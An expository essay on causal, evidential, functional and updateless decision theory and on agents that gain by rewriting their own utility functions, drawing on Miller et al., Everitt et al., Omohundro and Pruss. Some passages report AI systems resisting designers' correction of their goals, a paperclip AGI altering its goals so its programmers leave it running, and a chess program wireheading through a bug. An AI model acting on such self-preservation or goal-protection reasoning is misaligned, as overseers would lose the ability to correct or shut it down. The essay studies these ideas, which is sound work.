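# Functional and updateless decision theory for agents that can gain by changing their own preferences

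## Utility functions, predictors and commitment

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its preferences and beliefs. It usually treats the preferences as fixed, but some agents would better satisfy their current preferences by changing them. Blackmail is a clear example. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to expose a man's secret only because she expects him to pay. He dislikes losing money but dislikes scandal more, so he would pay, and she knows it. If he hated giving in to blackmail so much that he would rather suffer the scandal, and she knew that, she would have no reason to threaten him. Even by his current preferences, then, he would be better off if he could come to hate giving in and make sure blackmailers knew about it.

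*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes this manoeuvre for an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, that can rewrite its own goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The reasoning also applies to agents that aren't machines, provided they can change and somebody tries to predict what they will do.

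### What an agent wants

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants for its own sake. The ranking is based on preferences, which are comparisons between two options. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli set out the usual formal requirements on preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that meet these requirements put the options in order, and the utility function assigns a number to each position.

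Under uncertainty the distances between the numbers matter as well, since the agent has to weigh a small chance of a great loss against a small loss that is certain. It does this with expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. In all the cases below, dollars stand for utility, so a coin toss for $100 has an expected utility of 50. Nearly everyone in the field accepts this formula, but they disagree about what "if" means.

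A change of preferences, in the strict sense, replaces one utility function with another. Much of what people call a change of mind leaves the utility function as it was. If the blackmailer's target learns that the blackmailer means to publish whether he pays or not, he no longer wants to pay, because paying won't prevent the scandal. He still cares about money and scandal as he did before, and if he finds out that the information was false, he will want to pay again. But if he comes to hate the payment itself, he will refuse even when he knows that the money would buy silence. Strohmaier and Messerli call this kind of change fundamental. They argue that it happens to people, against an older view, common among economists, that treats preferences as given. Miller and colleagues add a borderline case in which an agent wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another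 if it is false. The agent doesn't need a new utility function when it finds the proof, because the old one already covered both possibilities.

An agent that considers replacing its utility function can judge the replacement only by its original one. This normally gives it a reason to keep the original. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will decide whether to want thumbtacks instead by working out which preference leads to more paperclips. The blackmailer's target is unusual because changing its utility function leads to a better outcome by the original one.

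The target of blackmail also has other ways of becoming someone who does not pay. He might change only what he does, and refuse even though he dreads the scandal as much as ever. He might change what he wants, and come to hate paying. Or he might change the rule he uses to choose an act based on his wants and beliefs. A blackmailer interested only in whether the money will arrive has no reason to care which of these changes occurred, but the target does, because new wants would affect all his later choices, including those that involve no blackmailer.

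A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Pay if a letter comes, otherwise do nothing" is a policy, and so is "do nothing, whether or not a letter comes". An agent can judge whole policies before it has observed anything, or it can wait and pick the best action after seeing what happens. A commitment is a step the agent takes now that makes a later action certain or more likely, even if the agent would by then prefer another.

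### Newcomb's problem

A predictor is a party that forecasts what an agent will do and acts on the forecast before the agent acts. The forecast may come from a mental picture of the agent, notes on paper or a computer simulation. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

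| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome. "The probability of o if a" is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of outcome o given that the agent did a. An agent that learns it has taken one box can be 99% confident that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000.

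Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Neither choice changes what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent typically leaves with $1,000.

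The evidential agent gets the money in Newcomb's problem, but its theory can also lead it to choose an act that is good news and brings no benefit. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refraining would be good news about one's arteries but would not heal them, so an evidential agent that refrains gives up a pleasure for nothing. This applies to the simple version of the theory, which some of its defenders have amended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the causal view that a good decision aims at the good and not at signs of it. Defenders of this view say that in Newcomb's problem somebody has arranged to reward irrational people, and that the reward does not make them rational.

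A causal agent can have reason to commit to taking only box B if it gets the chance before the predictor makes her forecast. Suppose someone offers it a binding commitment at that point, and the predictor will take the commitment into account. Accepting would affect the forecast, and therefore what she puts in the box. With the commitment, the agent expects $990,000. Without it, the agent knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor will very probably foresee this, so it expects $11,000. By its own causal reasoning, it should pay up to $979,000 for the commitment. At these stakes, the commitment is worth having as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the same offer comes a minute after she has filled the boxes, the causal agent will refuse it even if it is free, because committing can no longer change what is in the boxes and would lose the agent $1,000.

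Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with an offer to bind the same agent never to smoke. The agent would refuse that offer whenever it was made, because a lesion makes no predictions for the commitment to influence.

Causal decision theorists can reply without giving up two-boxing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can agree that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. These views are consistent because preparing and choosing are separate acts with separate effects. However, a causal agent can then foresee choices of its own that it would pay money to prevent, and it does badly whenever it had no chance to prepare.

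### A blackmailer who predicts

Discussions of decision theories usually use a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Yudkowsky and Soares tell a simpler version. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information and cost each of them $1,000,000. She cannot stop the program after starting it; only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving her letter, and her predictions about this agent are perfect. When the letter arrives, should the agent pay?

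A causal agent pays because the program is running, payment will stop it, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential agent also pays, although it succeeded with the boxes. In that problem it chose without knowing what box B contained, so its choice could still be evidence about the contents. Here it has already read the letter and knows that the program is running. Given that, paying is evidence of a $1,000 loss and refusing is evidence of a $1,000,000 loss. The blackmailer can predict that both agents will reason this way, so she starts the program, and each agent loses $1,000.

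If either the causal or the evidential agent were the sort that refuses to pay, it would not have received the letter. Both can work this out in advance, so Yudkowsky and Soares hold that both would pay for the opportunity to bind themselves to refuse. The causal agent would do so because the commitment prevents the letter. The evidential agent, which has not yet seen a letter, would do so because having made the commitment is strong evidence that none will come. At these stakes, the commitment is worth up to $1,000 to an agent that is otherwise sure to get the letter. Its value depends heavily on the blackmailer's caution. If she would start the program whatever she predicted, the commitment would turn a loss of $1,000 into one of $1,000,000.

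Announcing a refusal would not help, because the blackmailer knows that the agent will have every reason to go back on it once the program is running. A threat or promise is credible only if the other side has grounds to believe that its maker will carry it out. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can supply such grounds by making the claim true. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Buying the house at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller, who can inspect the bet, has to take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet leaves the buyer's preferences unchanged and alters only what his choices will cost him. Schelling points out that if the seller never learns of the bet,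 the buyer has restricted his own choices without gaining anything.

A commitment can be visible and binding but still come too late. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a larger version of the blackmail, in which the agent is a computer program that trades on the stock market. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If the agent expects him to steal its source code tomorrow, causal reasoning leads it to bind itself today not to pay. But he may already have a copy of the original code before the agent gets a chance to bind itself. In that case, even if the chance comes before he decides whether to release the virus, he will use the copy to predict whether the agent takes it.

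The causal agent reasons that nothing it does now affects what the researcher finds in the copy. If the copy shows that the agent will bind itself, the researcher won't release the virus, and the commitment is unnecessary. If the copy shows that the agent will stay free to pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and the agent would rather lose $100 million than be bound to lose $150 million. So it declines the commitment. If it were convinced that the copy shows it staying free, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being bound. The researcher sees this reasoning in the code and releases the virus.

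A causal agent would therefore not fully fix this weakness even if it could rewrite its own decision rule. It would protect itself against predictors that study it after the change, but keep paying those that had already studied it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the fix has to be in the agent's initial decision rule. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory are two proposals for such a rule.

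## When an agent gains by changing what it wants

As the paperclip example showed, an agent usually has reason to keep its utility function, because it judges any replacement by the one it already has. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that this would lead almost all advanced artificial systems to protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win games of chess. The robot would resist any attempt to make it want to play checkers as well, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

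The argument assumes that the agent can predict how its changed self would act and that it judges the results by its current utility function. If either assumption is false, the agent may well change what it wants, even when the change serves it badly.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into a set of theorems. At each step in the paper's model, the agent takes an outward action, such as a chess move, and picks the utility function it will use at the next step. It can pick any function, including its current one. (In another version, it picks its next policy instead.) The environment then produces a percept, which is what the agent observes next.

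Every step brings a utility u between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the sum

u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

where h₁ is the history up to the end of the next step, h₂ the history one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. Since the agent may change along the way, the sum is ambiguous: u could be the utility function it has now or the one it will have by then, and its forecast of later moves could assume its present policy or its future one. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that settle this differently.

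| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later moves to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Adopts a function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

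A hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. The sum is then 1/(1 − γ), its highest possible value. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers it can reset its own utility function through a bug in its text interface. A hedonistic program would make the switch and then have no reason to play well.

An ignorant agent expects to keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. It therefore rates two actions equally if they differ only in how they modify it, so it may damage its own circuits by accident.

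The realistic agent is the one Omohundro's argument describes. If it starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good moves by that function. In the proof, the agent is considering a successor that would make a worse move after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept some probability, this flaw lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. The agent could make the same outward move now and keep its present policy, so it will not choose the flawed successor. It may still rewrite itself to run faster. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches. Everitt and colleagues also point out a drawback, which is that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function.

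The proof compares two successors that face the same percepts. This requires an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. The probability of the next percept may depend on the agent's past outward moves and on earlier percepts, but not on what the agent has done to itself:

P(percept | moves, percepts, modifications) = P(percept | moves, percepts)

They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals have some integrity. The assumption also means that nobody in the model can look inside the agent and act on what they find.

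A blackmailer who reads utility functions would break the assumption. Suppose she inspects her target's utility function before deciding whether to send a letter, and he does nothing outwardly before she decides. If he has kept his original utility function, the letter arrives, he pays, and he loses $1,000. If he has come to hate paying, no letter arrives and he loses nothing. The percept differs between the two cases even though his outward behaviour up to that point is the same. A realistic agent in his position, still judging by its current utility function and forecasting correctly, would choose to come to hate paying. Everitt and colleagues do not consider observers of this kind. Their theorem holds for the world they describe, but it does not cover an agent whose utility function others can read.

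### Omohundro's three exceptions

Omohundro himself lists three exceptions in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper. All three arise because an agent has to store its utility function in the physical world.

One exception is an agent whose utility function refers to itself. Suppose its utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. It does best by overwriting that function with one that is always zero. Omohundro calls this kind of self-referring function obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build a system with it. Another exception is an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of storage, which may gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. He thinks this is unlikely to matter much either.

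He finds the remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. When two agents are in conflict, retaliating after an attack would leave the victim worse off without undoing the harm, so an opponent may reasonably expect the agent not to retaliate. The agent can respond by adding a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retribution harms the agent itself, and then showing the opponent its new preferences. The opponent now has reason to expect retaliation and may decide not to attack, in which case the agent never has to retaliate. This outcome is better than the alternative by the agent's original utility function, which gives value to not being attacked but none to retribution.

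The deterrent works only if the opponent believes what it sees. In a passage that Miller and colleagues quote from the 2008 paper, Omohundro acknowledges that this "introduces additional complexities".

An agent may also accept a change because somebody else demands it. Omohundro suggests that a system with no money left might agree, for a fee, to want to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed, and a criminal system might take on law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. In each case the agent gives up part of what it wants because it expects to lose more by refusing.

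### When the change pays

Miller and colleagues give a general criterion that covers these cases. A rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current one. Written with the formula for expected utility, with U for the original function and U′ for the new one, the agent should adopt U′ if and only if

Σ P(o if it adopts U′) × U(o) > Σ P(o if it keeps U) × U(o)

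The agent scores outcomes with its original utility function, U, whether or not it switches to U′. Switching affects only the probabilities of those outcomes, by changing how others treat the agent and how the agent later acts. Because the changed agent will pursue U′, some of its later acts will probably be worse by U. Better treatment from others has to make up for that loss for the switch to be worthwhile.

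Their paper opens with an example of this trade, in which programmers have built an AGI that wants only paperclips and worry that it may one day turn them into paperclips. The AGI could promise to spare them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. It therefore changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Suppose that, if left running, the AGI would make 1,000 tons of paperclips with its original function and 500 tons with the new one. If the programmers are sure to leave the changed AGI running but have only a 10% chance of leaving the original running, the change raises the expected output from 100 tons to 500. The AGI should make the change if its chance of being left running without it is below 50%.

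Miller and colleagues think the criterion will usually be met only if two further conditions hold. First, the agent must care how others will interact with it. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would gain little from better treatment, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its utility function. Second, the utility function must be at least partly observable, since others will not respond to a change they cannot detect. An agent that gets utility directly from changing its utility function can meet the criterion without either condition.

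Wireheading can look like another exception. A wireheading agent directly raises an internal counter of its success, without doing what the counter was meant to measure. Miller and colleagues reply that such an agent wanted a high count all along, and observers were wrong about its goal. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, does not apply the criterion at all, because it scores each future by the utility function it will have at the time.

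### Promises, threats and bargains

Miller and colleagues then describe a game between an AGI and a woman called Alice, who moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AGI is better off if she plays Nice. They give no payoffs, so suppose Nice is worth $10 to the AGI and costs Alice $2, while Mean leaves both with nothing.

The AGI promises Alice $4 if she plays Nice. If she does and the AGI pays, she comes out $2 ahead and the AGI comes out $6 ahead. But once she has played Nice, the AGI can get $10 instead by breaking its promise. Alice foresees that it will, so she plays Mean.

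Suppose instead that the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word lowers its utility by the equivalent of k dollars. After Alice has played Nice, breaking the promise is worth 10 − k to the AGI and keeping it is worth 6, so the AGI keeps its promise if k is more than 4. Alice can see this, so in that case she plays Nice. The AGI never incurs the penalty and gains $6 by its original utility function.

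The same change can support a threat. Suppose the AGI can punish Alice for playing Mean, at a cost of $3 to itself and $5 to her. Once she has played Mean, an unchanged AGI gains nothing by spending the $3, so she can ignore its threat. If the changed AGI would lose more than $3 in utility by failing to carry out a threat, it will punish her. Alice then loses $2 by playing Nice and $5 by playing Mean, so she plays Nice.

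| | Original utility function | Visible penalty for breaking its word |
|---|---|---|
| AGI promises a reward | Alice plays Mean: AGI $0, Alice $0 | Alice plays Nice: AGI $6, Alice $2 |
| AGI threatens punishment | Alice plays Mean: AGI $0, Alice $0 | Alice plays Nice: AGI $10, Alice −$2 |

A successful threat costs the AGI less than a successful promise, because the AGI pays no reward. But a threat is riskier, because if Alice does not notice that the AGI's preferences have changed, she plays Mean and the AGI spends $3 punishing her. If she notices with probability q, changing its preferences to make the threat is worth 10q − 3(1 − q) to the AGI, which is positive only if q is above 3/13, or about 23%. A promise carries no such risk in this game, because if Alice does not believe it, she plays Mean and the AGI owes her nothing.

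Agents that meet repeatedly have another reason to keep their word, because they want others to trust them next time. Miller and colleagues agree that reputation could make it less valuable for an agent to change its preferences, but they argue that the ability to change also weakens reputation. An AGI that had publicly cheated Alice could win back trust by modifying itself afterwards, so it would have less to lose by cheating her. Others would know this and rely less on its reputation. They might also wonder why an AGI that could make itself honest had not done so. Miller and colleagues compare it to a person who, before a first date or a criminal trial, could cast a spell that everyone knew would force him to tell the truth. If he chose not to cast it, people would trust him less than if no such spell existed.

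But an agent can also lose by making itself incapable of lying. In another of their games, an AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if he can't tell. An AGI that cannot lie will announce when its castle is strong, so the attacker will take silence as a sign of weakness and the AGI will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker always raids the fields. If the castle is worth $100 and a raid costs $20, an AGI that cannot lie loses $50 on average, compared with $20 for one that can. An AGI that might have to play both this game and Alice's would do better to penalise only broken promises and unfulfilled threats, so that it can still lie about the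 castle's strength.

The effect of a change in preferences can also depend on whether the other party has made the same change. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly and intensely dislikes getting less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both have this dislike, no split satisfies both, and they get nothing. Suppose two unchanged agents would settle on $50 each, and each agent must decide whether to change without knowing what the other will do. If the other agent changes with probability p, changing is worth 80(1 − p) and staying the same is worth 50(1 − p) + 20p. Changing is therefore better only if p is below 60%.

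### Why not just behave differently?

Miller and colleagues present an obvious objection to this as a riddle. Let π be the best behaviour as measured by the agent's original utility function U, and π′ the best behaviour as measured by its new function U′. If the agent gains by changing U to U′, then π′ must lead to better results than π as measured by U. But π was supposed to be the best behaviour by that measure. And if π′ is better, the agent could apparently adopt π′ and keep U.

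They answer that π′ can include changing the utility function. They imagine a villain with a neuroscanner that reads utility functions. He threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts the function he demands. An agent that kept U and imitated the changed agent in every other way would fail the scan, so the best behaviour, judged by U, includes giving up U.

The model of Everitt and colleagues shows why the scanner matters. They prove that for any policy that includes self-modification, one that takes the same outward actions without it does equally well by the original function. So in their model the objection is correct, because the agent can always get the same result by changing its behavior instead of its preferences. But the proof assumes modification independence, and the villain violates that assumption by responding to the modification itself.

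The scanner does not fully resolve the riddle in the games with Alice. She cares about the AGI's utility function only because it shows whether she will get her $4. She would also play Nice for an unchanged AGI if she were confident that it would pay. The unchanged AGI does badly because it would break its promise, and she knows this. An agent that could stick to a policy of keeping its promises might get the $6 without changing its preferences. Functional and updateless decision theory are designed to exploit this possibility. Miller and colleagues leave the choice of decision theory aside, though they expect it to matter for cases such as blackmail.

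Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar point about evidential decision theory. An evidential agent might believe that its choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might then adopt the goal of helping those agents, because adopting it would be good evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping the agent. Bostrom notes that the agent might get an equivalent outcome without the new goal, by choosing at each moment to act as if it had that goal.

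### An agent that can only lower its utilities

An agent that changes its utility function to resist blackmail has to decide how large a change to make, and it has to be unable or unwilling to reverse the change later. The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives a simple model of both problems in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (2015). John, who is very good at predicting Patrick's behaviour, blackmails Patrick because he expects him to pay. Patrick could adopt a policy of refusing, but Pruss objects that he could also drop the policy once the threat arrived, and would then be better off doing so.

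Pruss therefore changes the agent's power so that it can lower the utility of any scenario but never raise it. He thinks of this as a model of commitment, in which a promise lowers the utility only of the scenarios where the agent breaks it. Keeping a promise adds no utility, because otherwise people would have reason to promise things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

The size of the penalty that Patrick needs depends on the stakes. Suppose, as in the earlier blackmail case, that John demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. Patrick attaches an extra penalty of k to paying. If the threat arrives, his options are worth:

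- Pay: −1,000 − k
- Refuse: −1,000,000

Refusing is better for Patrick if −1,000,000 > −1,000 − k, so k must be more than $999,000. At $999,000 he is indifferent. If John knows that the penalty is higher than that, he predicts that Patrick will refuse and makes no threat. Patrick then pays neither the $1,000 nor the penalty.

More generally, the penalty has to exceed the threatened damage minus the amount demanded. A penalty of $1,000,000 stops John but would not stop a blackmailer who demanded $1,000 and threatened $2,000,000 of damage. Patrick would prefer paying, at −$1,001,000, to refusing, at −$2,000,000, so he would pay and suffer the penalty too. If he doesn't know what threats he will face, he needs a penalty larger than any damage someone might plausibly threaten.

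Patrick loses nothing by having a very large penalty as long as it deters threats, but it commits him to accepting the damage if a threat comes anyway. Suppose he is certain to face John's threat without the penalty and faces it with probability ε with the penalty. He then expects to lose $1,000 without the penalty and ε × $1,000,000 with it, so the penalty is worth having only if ε is below 0.1%.

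He also has to decide which payments count as giving in. Miller and colleagues note that blackmail is hard to separate from ordinary bargaining, such as a barista's refusal to hand over a latte for less than $3.95. A penalty on every payment made under pressure would interfere with a lot of harmless trade.

Pruss suggests that the agent could create the penalty by making a promise, or by building a robot that will zap him painfully if he gives in. The robot, like Schelling's bet, adds something Patrick already dislikes to one of the outcomes, so it doesn't strictly change his preferences. They would change if he came to hate the payment itself. Either penalty must be worth more than $999,000 to stop John, but if Patrick pays anyway, his original utility function counts the pain of the zap and ignores the new hatred. Pruss adds that an agent with this power would also penalise itself for taking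 both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The second box always adds $1,000, so a slightly larger penalty is enough if the agent sets it before the predictor makes her forecast.

The power to lower utilities is useful only before the threat, when it can still affect what John does. After that, lowering the value of an option can never make the best available option better. Suppose Patrick has set a penalty of $1,000,000 and John threatens him regardless. Refusing is worth −$1,000,000 and paying is worth −$1,001,000. If Patrick lowered refusing's value to −$1,002,000, he would pay and end up with −$1,001,000, which is worse than if he had left his utilities alone.

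If Patrick could also raise his utilities, he could cancel the penalty when the threat arrived. Paying would again be worth −$1,000, much better than −$1,000,000. If John foresees this, he makes the threat, and Patrick loses $1,000, as he would have without the penalty.

Whether Patrick would cancel the penalty depends on how he judges the change. Pruss thinks a broken commitment makes the agent's life worse, so in Pruss's view removing the penalty is a real gain. But suppose Patrick has come to hate paying and judges every change by the utility function he has at the time. When the threat arrives, that function values paying at −$1,001,000, even if another change would stop him from minding it. He therefore judges making himself willing to pay to be worse than refusing, and he keeps his hatred of paying for the same reason the chess robot refuses to take up checkers.

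## How functional and updateless decision theory choose

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are meant to give an agent the benefit of a commitment it never had the chance to make. FDT changes what the agent imagines when it compares its options. Under UDT, the agent judges whole policies by the beliefs it had before it observed anything.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea behind FDT with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly will too, though no signal passes between them. They agree because they compute the same sum, and they would agree even if humans had built one and aliens the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the behaviour of both machines depends on the same mathematical function. The chance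 that a cosmic ray makes one of them go wrong weakens the connection but doesn't remove it.

Ordinary cause and effect is a special case of this dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes also depends on the sum. A coincidence doesn't involve such dependence. Two calculators may both be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green model, the other would still be pink.

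A predictor with an accurate model of an agent has already used it to work out what the agent will decide in a given situation. The forecast and the decision are in effect results of the same calculation, so FDT treats the forecast as depending on the decision. The lesion in the smoking case contains no model of anyone, so FDT treats the cancer as independent of the agent's decision.

The same reasoning applies to an agent playing against a copy of itself. Suppose two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting adds $1,000 either way. Her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent asks which choice the reasoning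 she shares with her twin should lead to. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads to cooperation and $1,000 if it leads to defection, so she cooperates.

### The functional rule

All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, but they calculate it differently. Write V for the utility of the outcome and x for what the agent has observed. The agent chooses the act a with the highest value of:

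- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value and the vertical bar for "given". Judea Pearl's do operator sets a variable to some value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the answer that the agent's decision calculation gives for P, G and the observation x.

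An FDT agent chooses the answer that would lead to the best expected outcome if its calculation gave that answer. When comparing answers, it varies the calculation's output and therefore any accurate forecast of that output, while a CDT agent varies only the physical act and its effects. An FDT agent uses its observation only to identify which output it is choosing. It still counts scenarios in which it would have seen something else, which a CDT agent discards.

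In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent supposes that its calculation gives the answer "one box" and finds a 99% probability that the predictor has filled box B. If it supposes the answer is "both boxes", the probability is 1%. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, as they were for the evidential agent, so the FDT agent takes one box.

FDT and EDT disagree about whether to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and surviving is worth $1,000,000. The lesion causes cancer in 99% of the people who have it, and 1% of everyone else gets cancer. If the EDT agent takes smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, it values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so it refrains. When the FDT agent supposes that its decision procedure has a different output, it leaves the probability of cancer, p, unchanged. Refraining is then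 worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so the agent smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the smoking case, partly because it requires an agent that doesn't know its own desires. They make its point instead with an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a letter about termites. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If the probability of termites is t, an agent that pays such letters loses t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and one that refuses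 loses only t × $1,000,000. Causal and FDT agents both refuse.

### Boxes the agent can see into

In another version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full.

Causal and evidential agents now agree. They take both boxes, because the two together are worth $1,001,000 and box B alone is worth $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find box B empty.

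The FDT agent considers what its calculation should output on seeing a full box. If the output is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor has filled box B and the agent gets $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that she has wrongly left it empty, in which case the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If the output is "both boxes", the agent gets $1,001,000 when the predictor errs and $1,000 when she doesn't:

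0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares write the $10,010 as "$110,00", apparently a misprint. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see the million.

This looks odd, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people would take both boxes. They answer with Derek Parfit's story about a man dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once there, he gains nothing by paying. Many people still think he should pay, yet the story has the same structure as the transparent boxes. In both cases, the agent receives something worth $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases can't settle the matter because they depend too much on how the story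 is told.

### Choosing a whole policy

Wei Dai proposed UDT in a 2009 post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe its central idea as not updating one's beliefs after making an observation. Abram Demski, who defends both FDT and UDT, gives a compact statement of the rule in his comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019): evaluate the expected utility of policies according to the prior. The prior is the set of probabilities that the agent starts with. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

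EU(π) = Σ P(o if π) × U(o)

where P is the prior, and then does whatever π assigns to the observation it makes. With transparent boxes there are four policies to compare.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

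The agent adopts the policy in the first row. When it sees the million, it takes one box, and it doesn't redo the calculation with the million as a given.

The agent can still learn from what it sees. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to go on ordering them, because the prior favours avocado, even after tasting both avocado and hummus and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski replies that "order whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and that it beats "always order avocado" even when judged by the prior. Usually the best policy has the agent do what it would have done after updating. The exceptions are cases where the agent's response to an observation affects how likely it is to make that observation.

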